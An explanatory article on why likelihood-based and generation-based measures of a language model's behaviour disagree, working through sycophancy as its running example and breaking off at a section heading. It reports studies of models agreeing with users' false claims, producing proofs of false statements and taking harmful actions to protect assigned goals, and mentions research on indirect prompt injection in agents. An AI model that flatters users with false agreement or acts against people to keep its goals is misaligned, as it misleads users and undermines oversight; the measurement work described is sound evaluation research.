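# When Likelihood-Based and Generation-Based Measures of a Language Model's Behaviour Disagree

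## What do likelihood-based and generation-based measures compute?

Given a passage, a language model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It can write by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Researchers can therefore measure a model's behaviour in two ways. They can supply a text and record the probability the model assigns to it, which is a likelihood-based measure, or they can let the model write and score the result, which is a generation-based measure. The two often give different results for the same model and behaviour, and sometimes they rank models differently. This matters to anyone who reports how often a model misbehaves, compares models on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), or wants to define a behaviour by collecting examples of it.

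The running example is agreement with a user's false claim, a form of sycophancy. For instance, a user writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?" and the model agrees, although the capital is Canberra. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) counts this as sycophancy in the strict sense only if the model has learned that the claim is false, so its dataset keeps only facts that the model judges correctly. Without this filter, agreement from a model that had never learned Australia's capital would also count as sycophancy.

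### From tokens to the probability of a reply

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities summing to one. Suppose that after the Sydney question the first token of the reply is "Yes" with probability 0.20 and "No" with probability 0.60. The remaining 0.20 is spread thinly over "Actually", "Right", "The" and thousands of others. (These figures, like the rest in the Sydney example, are illustrative.)

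The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule. For a prompt x and a reply y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

If the reply "Yes, that's right." splits into five tokens with probabilities 0.20, 0.90, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.50, each conditional on the tokens before it, the product is 0.036. This is the probability that a reply starts with these words. To get the probability that the reply also ends there, we multiply by the conditional probability of the end-of-reply marker.

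Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The natural logarithm of 0.036 is −3.32, measured in units called nats. A difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

A program generates text by picking a token at each position and feeding it back into the model. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time, so the reply to the Sydney question always opens with "No". Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so one reply in five opens with "Yes". A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the randomness by dividing every logit by T before the softmax. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while T = 0.5 makes "No" nine times as likely as "Yes" instead of three times. Another setting, nucleus sampling, restricts the draw to the most probable tokens that together make up a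 chosen share of the probability. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, gives the example of the top 10%.

The type of model also matters. Developers train a base model only to predict text, so it may well continue the Sydney question with a second question, as if completing a quiz or a forum thread. Further training to follow instructions produces an instruction-tuned model, which tries to answer the question. Evaluators often use likelihood-based measures for base models and generation-based measures for instruction-tuned ones. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of commonsense reasoning in more than 100 languages, compares the probabilities that base models assign to supplied solutions, but has instruction-tuned models write up to 2,048 tokens.

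### Readouts from supplied text

A readout is the way an evaluator takes an answer from a model. The cheapest is the answer-token probability: the probability of an answer label, such as "A" or "Yes", as the next token. Evaluators usually rescale it over the listed options. With options a₁ to aₖ,

q(aᵢ) = p(aᵢ | x) / [p(a₁ | x) + … + p(aₖ | x)].

The bracket is the option mass, the total probability on the listed answers before rescaling. In the Sydney example, the option mass is 0.80 and the rescaled probability of "Yes" is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a benchmark of Arabic and Islamic culture, rescales the probabilities of the labels A to D in the same way. It scores only the label so that the length of an answer does not affect the result. With two single-token labels, the rescaled probability depends only on the difference between their logits. *Characterizing When Language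 Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) uses that difference to measure whether a model prefers taking a harmful action to losing a goal assigned in its instructions.

Candidate scoring compares whole answers instead of labels. The evaluator writes out several replies and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each:

s(y) = ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

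The reply with the highest sum is selected. Each extra token can only lower the sum, which puts longer replies at a disadvantage, so many evaluators divide s(y) by the number of tokens, m. Dividing can change which reply is selected, even with the same model and replies. Suppose the rival reply is "No, the capital is Canberra.", with seven tokens and a total probability of 0.031. Its sum is −3.47, so "Yes, that's right." is selected with −3.32. Per token, the correction scores −0.50 and the agreement −0.66, so the correction is selected instead.

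*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) reports per-token scores because a short answer such as "(0,0)" would otherwise have an advantage over "no stationary points". *Global PIQA* divides the log-probability by the number of bytes. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares the raw sum of log-probabilities with two corrections. One divides the sum by the number of characters, and the other subtracts the log-probability of the answer without the question. The subtraction would penalise a stock phrase such as "Yes, that's right", which is fairly probable after almost anything.

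The same study also varies the prompt. The evaluator can leave the options out and score full answers, list the options with letters and score the letters, or list the options and score the full answers. The evaluator must then turn the scores into a result, and Qian and colleagues consider three: whether the right answer ranked first, its rescaled probability, or its probability without rescaling. Three prompt formats, three treatments of the sum and three results make 27 likelihood-based measures of one model on one set of questions.

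Loss drops the comparison between answers altogether. It is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to a set of texts. For N prompts with one supplied reply each,

L = −(1/N) × [ln p(y⁽¹⁾ | x⁽¹⁾) + … + ln p(y⁽ᴺ⁾ | x⁽ᴺ⁾)].

Lower loss means that the texts are more probable under the model. Some researchers average over tokens instead of texts, so a reported loss needs its unit. For example, "Yes, that's right." has a loss of 3.32 nats per reply or 0.66 nats per token. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) uses a similar measure, the sum of the log-likelihoods of the correct answers in a benchmark. The paper points out a drawback of this measure, which is that it ignores wrong answers with high probability.

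To measure sycophancy by loss, an evaluator needs a collection of sycophantic replies. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* provides a useful design, though it uses it to study classifiers that read a model's internal activity. For each of ten phrasings of the user's message, the paper fixes a reply and places exactly the same text after a true claim and after a false one. An evaluator could compute the loss on the reply in both cases and subtract. This would largely remove the effect of how common the phrase is in general, and the difference would reflect how much less probable the agreement becomes when the claim is false.

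### Scoring what the model writes

A generation-based measure starts from a behaviour set S: all the responses to a prompt that count as showing the behaviour. For the Sydney question S contains "Yes, that's right.", but also "Correct!", "It is, and it has a lovely harbour" and an enormous number of others. The behaviour rate is the total probability that the response falls in S,

p(S) = the sum of p(y | x) over all responses y in S.

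Evaluators can't list every response in S, so they estimate the sum by sampling. They sample n responses, a judge (a rule, a person or another model) labels each as showing the behaviour or not, and the estimate is the share of positive labels. If the samples are independent, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p stands for p(S). With a rate of 0.2 and 100 responses, the standard error is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.28. Halving the standard error takes 400 responses. Rare behaviour is harder to estimate. If it occurs in one response in a thousand, a sample of 100 contains no instance about nine times in ten. The formula covers only sampling error, and a judge that mislabels responses in a consistent direction will shift the estimate however large n is.

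*SyPS* (2026), a study of how far sycophancy depends on the wording of a prompt, labels a response 1 if it uncritically agrees with, endorses or validates the user's stated belief, and 0 otherwise. In some of its tasks, the model must finish with a fixed verdict, such as AGREE or DISAGREE, so a rule can assign the label. In others, the model answers freely and a judge based on GPT-4 assigns the label. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) avoids the judge by posing multiple-choice questions, having the user state a wrong answer, and instructing the model to reply with a single capital letter. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the user's letter. The paper separately counts other wrong answers to distinguish ignorance from deference. The sycophancy rate is still a generation-based measure, though a minimal one, because the model writes a letter and a rule labels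 it. It would be likelihood-based if the evaluator recorded the probabilities of the four letters instead.

*BrokenMath* (2025) examined much longer responses by giving ten models false mathematical statements to prove. GPT-5, the strongest of them at the time, produced a proof anyway in 29.0% of cases. No single token in such a response means "Yes", so a reader has to follow the text to see whether the model went along with the false statement.

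Responses sometimes need more than two labels. Jaipersaud and Creager sort them into those that take the harmful action, those that refuse, and those that do neither. In the Sydney example, suppose 20 replies in 100 agree, 70 correct the user and 10 change the subject. The behaviour rate is 0.20 across all replies and 20/90, or 0.22, among those that take a side. A low behaviour rate can come from a model that reliably corrects people or from one that rarely takes a side. An answer-token probability rescaled over "Yes" and "No" leaves out the third outcome.

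### One distribution behind every readout

All these measures depend on the same distribution, p(y | x). The probability of "Yes" as a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all complete responses that open with "Yes", including "Yes, many people think so, but it's Canberra." Candidate scoring uses the probabilities of a few individual responses, and loss averages over however many the evaluator collected. The generation-based estimate approximates the sum over S if the evaluator samples at temperature 1 with no truncation; any other setting draws from an altered distribution. When two measures disagree, it is therefore because the evaluator has summed over different responses, conditioned on a different prompt or labelled the responses differently.

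Supplied text is on-policy if it was sampled from the model being measured, under the conditions being studied. Text from any other source is off-policy, including text from people, another model, or the same model under a different prompt. If a researcher types a stock reply expressing agreement, that reply is off-policy even if the model could easily have written it, and the model's loss on it may differ considerably from its loss on the replies it would generate to express agreement.

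### Reasons for choosing each measure

The plainest argument for likelihood-based measures is that they take less compute. Hangya and colleagues count the forward passes, or runs of the network, that each method needs. Scoring one supplied answer takes one pass and comparing K answers takes K, while writing an answer takes one pass per token. When they recast four generation benchmarks in likelihood-based forms for eight open base models, evaluation time fell more than 35-fold on average, and in the most extreme case from nearly two hours to under a minute. For the Sydney question, comparing "Yes" and "No" takes a single pass, while sampling 100 replies of 100 tokens each would take 10,000 passes, and a judge would then have to assess the replies.

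Raimondi and colleagues give reliability as another reason to use likelihoods. A program that extracts answers from free text may miss a correct choice because the model put it inside a sentence, whereas scoring a supplied answer requires no parsing. Likelihood scores are also deterministic, so another laboratory can reproduce them without matching a random seed. Raimondi and colleagues also claim that likelihood ranking reduces the influence of option order, but this seems to hold only if the prompt leaves the options out. If the prompt lists options A to D, their order can still affect the probabilities, and Jaipersaud and Creager average over swapped options even though they measure probabilities.

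The argument for generation-based measures is that they resemble how people use models. Someone who puts a false claim to a chatbot gets a written reply rather than a ratio of two token probabilities, and that reply can hedge, correct itself halfway or avoid the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often choose the correct answer on popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question, though it grants that the format became popular because grading is objective and easy to automate. It recommends free-form answers, with a second model checking each against a reference answer, because judges without a reference agreed poorly with human graders. A model judging the Sydney replies should therefore be given "Canberra" as the reference answer.

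### Limits on access to probabilities

Evaluators of many commercial models cannot choose between the two kinds of measure, because they cannot obtain log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. The same instruction covers temperature and nucleus sampling, so evaluators cannot set those for these two models either. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for programs written with OpenAI's software, lists requests for log-probabilities as "Ignored". Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported on Google's forum that newer models returned none, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1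 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and a reply described this as working as intended for the 3.X models.

Partial access also restricts the readouts. Where OpenAI's interface returns log-probabilities, they cover only the tokens the model produced and at most 20 alternatives at each position. That is usually enough for an answer-token probability, as long as both labels are in the top 20. But evaluators can't directly score a reply they wrote themselves, which rules out ordinary candidate scoring and loss on supplied examples.

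Likelihood-based research therefore relies mostly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and comparisons between open-weight and closed models can mix the two measures. Raimondi and colleagues scored five open-weight models by per-token log-likelihood. For three closed models, they requested a written label at temperature zero and marked any badly formatted answer wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.9%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder 30B Instruct, scored 89.4%. Some of that 1.5-point gap may come from the different scoring methods, but it is impossible to tell how much from the published scores.

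## How can two readings of the same probability distribution disagree?

Several causes, often acting together, can make a likelihood-based measure disagree with a generation-based one. The examples below use invented figures to show each cause separately.

### Low option mass

Suppose the prompt for the Sydney question lists two options, A for agreeing with the user and B for disagreeing. The next token is "A" with probability 0.06 and "B" with probability 0.02. The other 0.92 goes to openings such as "Actually" and "Sydney". The option mass is 0.08, and rescaling by it gives 0.06 / 0.08, or 75% agreement.

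Now let the model write. Assume that replies opening with a letter keep to it. Of the replies with other openings, 10% end up agreeing, 80% disagree and 10% do neither. The rate of agreement is then

0.06 + 0.92 × 0.10 = 0.152,

or 15.2%. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The 75% describes the 8% of replies that open with a letter, and it goes wrong only when an evaluator applies it to the rest.

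Let m be the option mass, q the rescaled probability of agreement, and r the rate of agreement among replies with other openings. The written rate is mq + (1 − m)r, which differs from q by (1 − m)(r − q), so the gap is at most 1 − m. With an option mass of 0.99, that is one percentage point. With an option mass of 0.08 and q of about 0.75, the letter probabilities only limit the written rate to between 6% and 98%.

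Option mass, the share of next-token probability on the option letters, depends heavily on the prompt format. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reads decisions from the probabilities of these letters without generating any text. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B, option mass was 99.99% when the prompt used the model's chat format and 69.6% when the same text was a plain passage ending in "Answer:". For the base version, it was 66.1% with the plain passage and 0.13% with the chat format, which uses special markers that were absent from the base model's training. Nearly all the probability in the chat format went to tokens that continue those markers, such as "thought". Rescaling the 0.13% still produced a full set of answer probabilities, but accuracy on a public question set was 41.1%, compared with 76.6% for the plain passage.

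Low option mass doesn't always distort the results, though. The instruction-tuned model lost almost a third of its option mass in the plain format, yet its accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 89.6%. The effect depends on whether the missing replies would have favoured the same answers as the option letters, which we can't determine from the letter probabilities alone.

In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents and tested whether the models then treated fictional or made-up things as real, using prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". The combined probability of the two listed completions had a median below 0.05 for four of the seven phrasings of the question in the unmodified Qwen3-14B, and for five in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers therefore also sampled replies at temperature 0.8 and had another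 model label them. Across 72 combinations of model, training stage, method and type of thing, the two measures correlated at 0.974 but gave quite different levels. After one kind of training, Llama-3.3-70B gave well-known fictional things a rescaled 44.8% probability of being real, but only 17.6% of its classifiable sampled replies asserted that they were. Either measure would have been adequate for comparing the training methods, but the choice of measure affects the reported rate at which a model treats fiction as fact.

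The missing mass can also represent an answer. In experiments by Geuter and colleagues, the most probable token was "None" or "Neither" on a few questions whose options did not fit the case. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of a knowledge test, although its letter probabilities still ranked the options for each question.

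A simple precaution is to report the option mass next to the rescaled score. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in material that AI agents read, does this for eight models. It first adds up the probabilities of the tokens that amount to "A" or "B", since a vocabulary may hold several for each letter. The two letters together took nearly all the probability in seven models. In Qwen3.5-2B their combined probability averaged 0.924, and the paper treats that model's scores as noisier.

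### One meaning in several wordings

Adding up the probabilities of all the versions of a sentence is harder than doing so for a letter. Suppose the complete reply to the Sydney question is "Yes" with probability 0.20, "That's right" with 0.25 and "No" with 0.30. Agreement has a total probability of 0.45, so a judge who reads sampled replies will find more agreement than disagreement. But "No" is the most likely single string, so candidate scoring selects it over whichever agreeing reply the evaluator lists.

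*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem. In its example, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may well put most of its probability on "bathtub", which expresses the same idea but is not on the list. The wording of an option can even change which answer ranks higher. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

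Their correction, like the subtraction that Qian and colleagues test, allows for how likely an answer is without the question. It divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral lead-in, such as "because" or "the answer is:". The score is

P(answer | question) / P(answer | lead-in),

and they call its logarithm domain conditional pointwise mutual information. It measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, so a rare wording no longer suffers for being rare. If "No" has probability 0.20 after the lead-in and "That's right" has 0.10, their scores are 1.5 and 2.5, and agreement wins.

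However, the correction doesn't add the probabilities of the different wordings, so it may not select the meaning with the largest total. Swapping the two lead-in probabilities gives "No" a score of 3.0 against 1.25, although agreement still has a total of 0.45. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection. It adds that an answer that suits many questions is also probable after the lead-in, so the correction lowers its score even when it is right.

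In the original results, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it lowered accuracy on the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when competition between wordings can change the selected answer. Unlisted wordings can have at most the probability left over by the listed answers. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, even giving the remaining 0.10 to synonyms of "puddle" would bring its total to only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be selected. In the Sydney example, "Yes" and "No" differ by only 0.10 and 0.50 is left over, so counting unlisted wordings could reverse their ranking.

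Raising the option mass limits how many predictions competition between wordings can change. Wiegreffe and colleagues raised it by listing the options in the prompt and adding worked examples. For instruction-tuned models given two examples, this competition could have affected no more than 5% of predictions. But in two older base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, showing the options substantially reduced accuracy even though it raised the option mass. A model can learn from the prompt which strings count as answers without getting any better at choosing the correct one.

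### Length

Dividing a reply's summed log-probability by its length can change which reply candidate scoring selects, but only the undivided sum tracks how often the model writes each reply. If one reply has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1.0 each and another has six at −0.5 each, the short reply has the higher sum, −2.0 against −3.0, but the lower average. The replies' probabilities are 0.135 and 0.050, so sampling at temperature 1 produces the short one 2.7 times as often. The average does not correspond to the probability of either reply. Qian and colleagues make the same point about normalised scores in general, and one of their scores can exceed 1.

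Evaluators normalise by length because they usually care about meaning. A long answer tends to have more near-equivalent wordings than a short one, so its exact wording receives a smaller share of the probability of its meaning. Dividing by length corrects for this only roughly, and may correct too much or too little. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that it frequently overcorrects and favours long answers. The paper's proposed replacement computes the probability of each candidate given an explicit assumption about how answer lengths vary. It showed less length bias than either the sum or the average, and it needs no extra runs of the model.

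The direction of the bias isn't always predictable either, so an evaluator is better off measuring it on the task at hand than assuming it. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested two corrections, dividing by length and allowing for the answer's prior probability, on models that take images as well as text. Both helped when the correct option was shorter and hurt when it was longer. For division by length, this is the opposite of what the arithmetic above suggests.

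Per-token averages also depend on how a model splits text into tokens, as EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains. Two models may give every string the same probability but split text differently. If a reply has a log-probability of −3.0 in both, it scores −1.5 in the model that splits it into two tokens and −1.0 in the model that splits it into three. Dividing by the number of bytes instead avoids this. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used evaluation program, reports the per-byte score alongside the plain sum.

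When the evaluator writes the answers, the simplest solution is to make them equally long. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the numerical precision they run at, uses candidates such as "16-bit" that all have the same format and number of tokens.

These choices can matter as much as the choice between likelihood and generation. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian base models with two likelihood-based setups and got largely opposite rankings, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of −0.6. The top model in one setup came last in the other. The setups differed in five respects, including length normalisation and whether the prompt listed the options, so we can't attribute the reversal to length normalisation alone.

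### Decoding settings

In generation-based measures, the evaluator's decoding settings change the distribution from which replies are drawn. If a model gives one-word replies and agrees with a false claim with probability 0.40 on each of 100 prompts, greedy decoding produces no sycophantic replies, while sampling at temperature 1 produces about 40. If the probability is 0.60, greedy decoding produces 100 and sampling produces about 60.

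*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why sampling is more than a softened form of greedy decoding. Drawing each token in proportion to its probability, given the tokens so far, exactly reproduces the model's distribution over whole texts. Greedy decoding looks only one token ahead, so it can miss the most probable text. Suppose a reply opens with "No" with probability 0.60, then continues in one of several ways, none with a probability above 0.30. It opens with "Yes" with probability 0.40, then continues with "that's right" with probability 0.90. The most probable complete reply is "Yes, that's right", at 0.36, since no reply that starts with "No" exceeds 0.18. Scoring candidate replies by summed log-probability therefore selects "Yes, that's right", even though greedy decoding produces a reply that starts with "No".

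Temperatures between 0 and 1 usually give results between those at the two extremes, but truncation can remove a behaviour entirely. If a reply has three possible openings, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, nucleus sampling at 80% keeps only the first two. If the third is "Yes", no reply sampled this way will open with it.

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. Within a single benchmark, answers with higher probability were often more likely to be correct, especially for models with further training beyond text prediction. But decoding settings that raised the probability of the output did not reliably raise accuracy, and among several replies to the same prompt, the likelier ones were not consistently better. A likelihood score may therefore help predict which questions a model can answer but be a poor guide to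 which of its replies to a given question is right.

### Text written before the answer

An answer-token probability describes a model that has to answer at once. In ordinary use a model often writes something else first, and everything it writes affects what comes next. If r is the text before an answer a, the rate at which the answer appears in written replies is

the sum over r of p(r | x) × p(a | x, r).

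Suppose that in 90% of its responses the model first writes that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, after which it agrees with the user with probability 0.05. In the other 10%, it writes nothing relevant first and agrees with probability 0.80. The rate of agreement in its written responses is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125. An immediate readout, which measures the probability of agreement before the model writes anything, might well give 0.60. The two figures are consistent because the immediate readout is taken without the sentence about Canberra.

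The first token of a reply may not indicate the answer, because instruction-tuned models may begin with "Sure" or with a refusal. Wang and colleagues found that, for one model, the choice indicated by the first token differed from the choice in the written reply in more than 60% of cases. The opening may also have little effect on the final answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its top opening token a probability of 0.995, yet it solved school mathematics problems about as often when the researchers forced a different one.

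Having the model reason first is a more deliberate way to change its answer. Geuter and colleagues built a system that reads the probabilities of the option letters immediately and, if the highest is too low, writes up to 512 tokens of reasoning. It then reads the probabilities again after the words "Final answer:" and averages the two readings. For their largest model, a combined score for accuracy and calibration rose from 89.0 to 92.3, although the system reasoned on only about 15% of questions. Both readings are likelihood-based, but the second differs because its prompt includes the reasoning.

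### Sentences the model would hardly ever write

Scoring a whole supplied sentence causes a different problem, because the later words can affect the score even if the model would never have generated them. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) analyse this in an appendix to *Agree to Disagree?*, a study of misgendering in which likelihood-based and generation-based measures conflicted on 20.2% of test items. One item gives Aamari's pronouns as xe/xem/xyrs, describes Aamari as stoic, and continues with a blank followed by "rarely showed any emotion".

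The likelihood-based version puts "he", "she", "they" and "xe" in the blank and selects the one that makes the whole passage most probable per token. The generation-based version supplies only the text before the blank, lets the model continue and takes the first pronoun it writes. Let u be the text before the blank and v the text after it. Leaving the adjustment for length aside, the likelihood-based version selects the pronoun p* with the highest value of

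Pr(p | u) × Pr(v | u, p).

Generation depends only on the first factor, since the model has not seen v. If its next word is a pronoun, the probability that it differs from p* is

δ = 1 − Pr(p* | u) / [the sum of Pr(p | u) over all four pronouns].

Suppose the four pronouns have next-word probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, in the order above. If the ending is equally probable after each, p* is "he" and δ is 1 − 0.10/0.20 = 0.50. This is the lowest value these probabilities allow, and it comes entirely from sampling, which picks "he" only half the time. If the ending is instead three times as probable after "they" as after the others, the product for "they" exceeds the product for "he", so p* becomes "they" and δ rises to 0.80. The supplied ending changes the likelihood-based result without affecting the generated pronouns.

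The derivation treats every word as one token and assumes sampling without truncation, whereas the experiments sampled from the 50 most likely tokens with nucleus sampling at 95%. The derivation also seems to overstate disagreement in some cases, because the study records only whether a pronoun is correct. If p* is "he" and the model writes "she", Aamari counts as misgendered on both measures, but δ includes this as a disagreement. With the first set of numbers, the measures would then disagree 5% of the time, when the model writes "xe", rather than 50%. The formula is exact when p* is the correct pronoun and gives an upper limit otherwise.

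The same problem affects comparisons between complete replies. An evaluator might supply two stiffly worded answers to the Sydney question, one agreeing and one disagreeing, to which the model assigns probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁴. The first is a hundred times more likely, but the model will almost never write either, so the ratio shows very little about the replies it does write.

### Errors in labelling

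The generation-based figure can also be wrong, because it depends on a parser or judge that can make mistakes. Suppose a model agrees with the user in 15% of replies, and the judge misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The reported rate is then 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.22, or 22%, while a likelihood-based estimate of 15% would be correct.

Real error rates can be much higher. Wang and colleagues compared ways of extracting the chosen option from written answers to opinion surveys. String matching was correct 55% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model was correct 35% of the time when given no examples, and 99% of the time after training on about a thousand hand-labelled answers. A disagreement measured with either of the first two methods would have come largely from extraction errors.

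Results also depend on how a study scores unclear outputs. Subramonian and colleagues took the first pronoun in a generated text as the model's choice, though it may refer to somebody else. They counted a text with no pronoun as correct, so a model that only repeats the person's name passes. Nutter and colleagues discarded replies that their judge labelled "unknown". For made-up things, the judge could classify 32% of the replies from Llama-3.3-70B after one training method and 71% after the other. The model trained with the first method called the made-up thing real in 65.0% of its classified replies. If the researchers discarded the same share of replies for each thing tested, that is about 21% of all its replies. Counting the unknowns as denials narrowed the gap between the two methods but never reversed it.

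### What a better likelihood score can fix

An evaluator can largely remove the effects of length and wording by adding up the probabilities of many complete replies, including the end-of-reply marker, instead of picking the most probable of a few. The total for the listed replies that agree is a lower bound on the behaviour rate at temperature 1, and one minus the total for the listed replies that don't agree is an upper bound. Listing "Yes", "That's right" and "No" places the rate of agreement between 0.45 and 0.70, and each further reply narrows the range. This works for answers of a word or two, but for a page of text no feasible list would move the bounds far from 0 and 1.

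Likelihood-based measures can also account for decoding settings. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses the logits to calculate the probability that a model reproduces a passage under a chosen sampling scheme, without generating any text. The same calculation works for greedy decoding.

Text before the answer is harder to deal with. For questions that call for reasoning, *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge to their training data, has the model write its reasoning and then scores the supplied answer after it. This puts the answer in a realistic context, but the model could have reasoned in many other ways, and averaging over enough of them uses much of the compute that scoring saves. When option mass is low, an evaluator can measure it exactly but also has to generate some of the other replies to find out what they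 contain.

No formula can make an unlikely sentence representative of what a model writes, so the evaluator needs different sentences. The judge's errors don't affect the likelihood score, though the score can help expose them. If the option mass is 0.99 and the generation-based rate differs from the rescaled one by ten percentage points, the unlisted openings can explain at most one of those points. The evaluator should then check the decoding settings, the sample size, the judge, and whether each reply's final answer matches the letter it opens with.

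## Do answer probabilities and written answers give the same test scores and model rankings?

Answer probabilities and written answers can give a model similar average scores and still disagree on many individual questions. They can also give each model two different scores but rank the models in the same order. How much a disagreement matters therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants individual answers, a score or a ranking. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where it is easy to compare the most probable option with the one the model picks in its written answer.

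### Single questions

In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The questions included 414 about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. They asked each model each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the choice in the model's greedily decoded reply. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in 13.3% for the largest.

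Refusals explain a large part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B Chat declined to answer 51.4% of the survey questions, often because it treated them as too sensitive. The first-token readout could select the survey's "Refused" option, but a model that writes a refusal may still have put more probability on "B" than on "Refused". But a considerable share of the mismatches were unrelated to refusals.

The mismatch rate fell for five of the six models when the prompt told them to start with a single letter instead of only asking them to select an option. Adding an example of the format was less successful, and it can change which letter a model favours. The example ended in "Answer: C", and the letter probabilities of Llama 2 70B Chat then favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

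The same researchers also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison for three of the models and added Gemma 7B Instruct. The table shows the MMLU results, with the Gemma row from *Look at the Text* and the others from the first study.

| Model | Questions on which the readouts differ | Accuracy from first token | Accuracy from written answer |
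|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

The two readouts' scores can differ only because of questions where they pick different options, so the mismatch rate is an upper limit on the difference in accuracy. The actual difference is usually much smaller. For Llama 2 7B, the readouts disagreed on half of the questions, but their scores were only 6.1 points apart. Many of the disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, or have cancelled out because each readout was right on some questions that the other got wrong.

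The first six models rank in the same order on both readouts, despite the mismatches. The exception is Gemma 7B, which comes last by first-token probability but beats both of the smaller Llama 2 models by its written answers. Most of its replies began with "Answer:", so the letter came two tokens after the position where the probability was measured. Its ranking therefore depended on a phrasing habit unrelated to knowledge.

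Both studies also checked how much the answers depended on the order of the options. They shuffled the options, recorded which content the model chose each time, and calculated the entropy of its choices. This is zero if the model always chooses the same content and one bit if it divides its choices equally between two. In *Look at the Text*, the entropy on MMLU for Llama 2 7B was 1.04 bits for first-token answers and 0.68 for written answers. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.56, and for Mistral 7B, both were 0.52. Typing errors and swapped words had less effect than option order, but the pattern was similar.

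Wang and colleagues also tried a correction called PriDe, which estimates a model's general preference for each letter and removes it from the probabilities. For the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers still had less position bias than the corrected probabilities.

The survey questions gave a similar result, with written answers more consistent for five of the six models. But this is weaker evidence, because a model that refuses a question in every order counts as perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B, which refused the most, also had the largest gap between the readouts (1.19 bits against 0.41 with the least strict instruction). MMLU is the better test because it has fewer sensitive questions.

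### Rankings on three benchmarks

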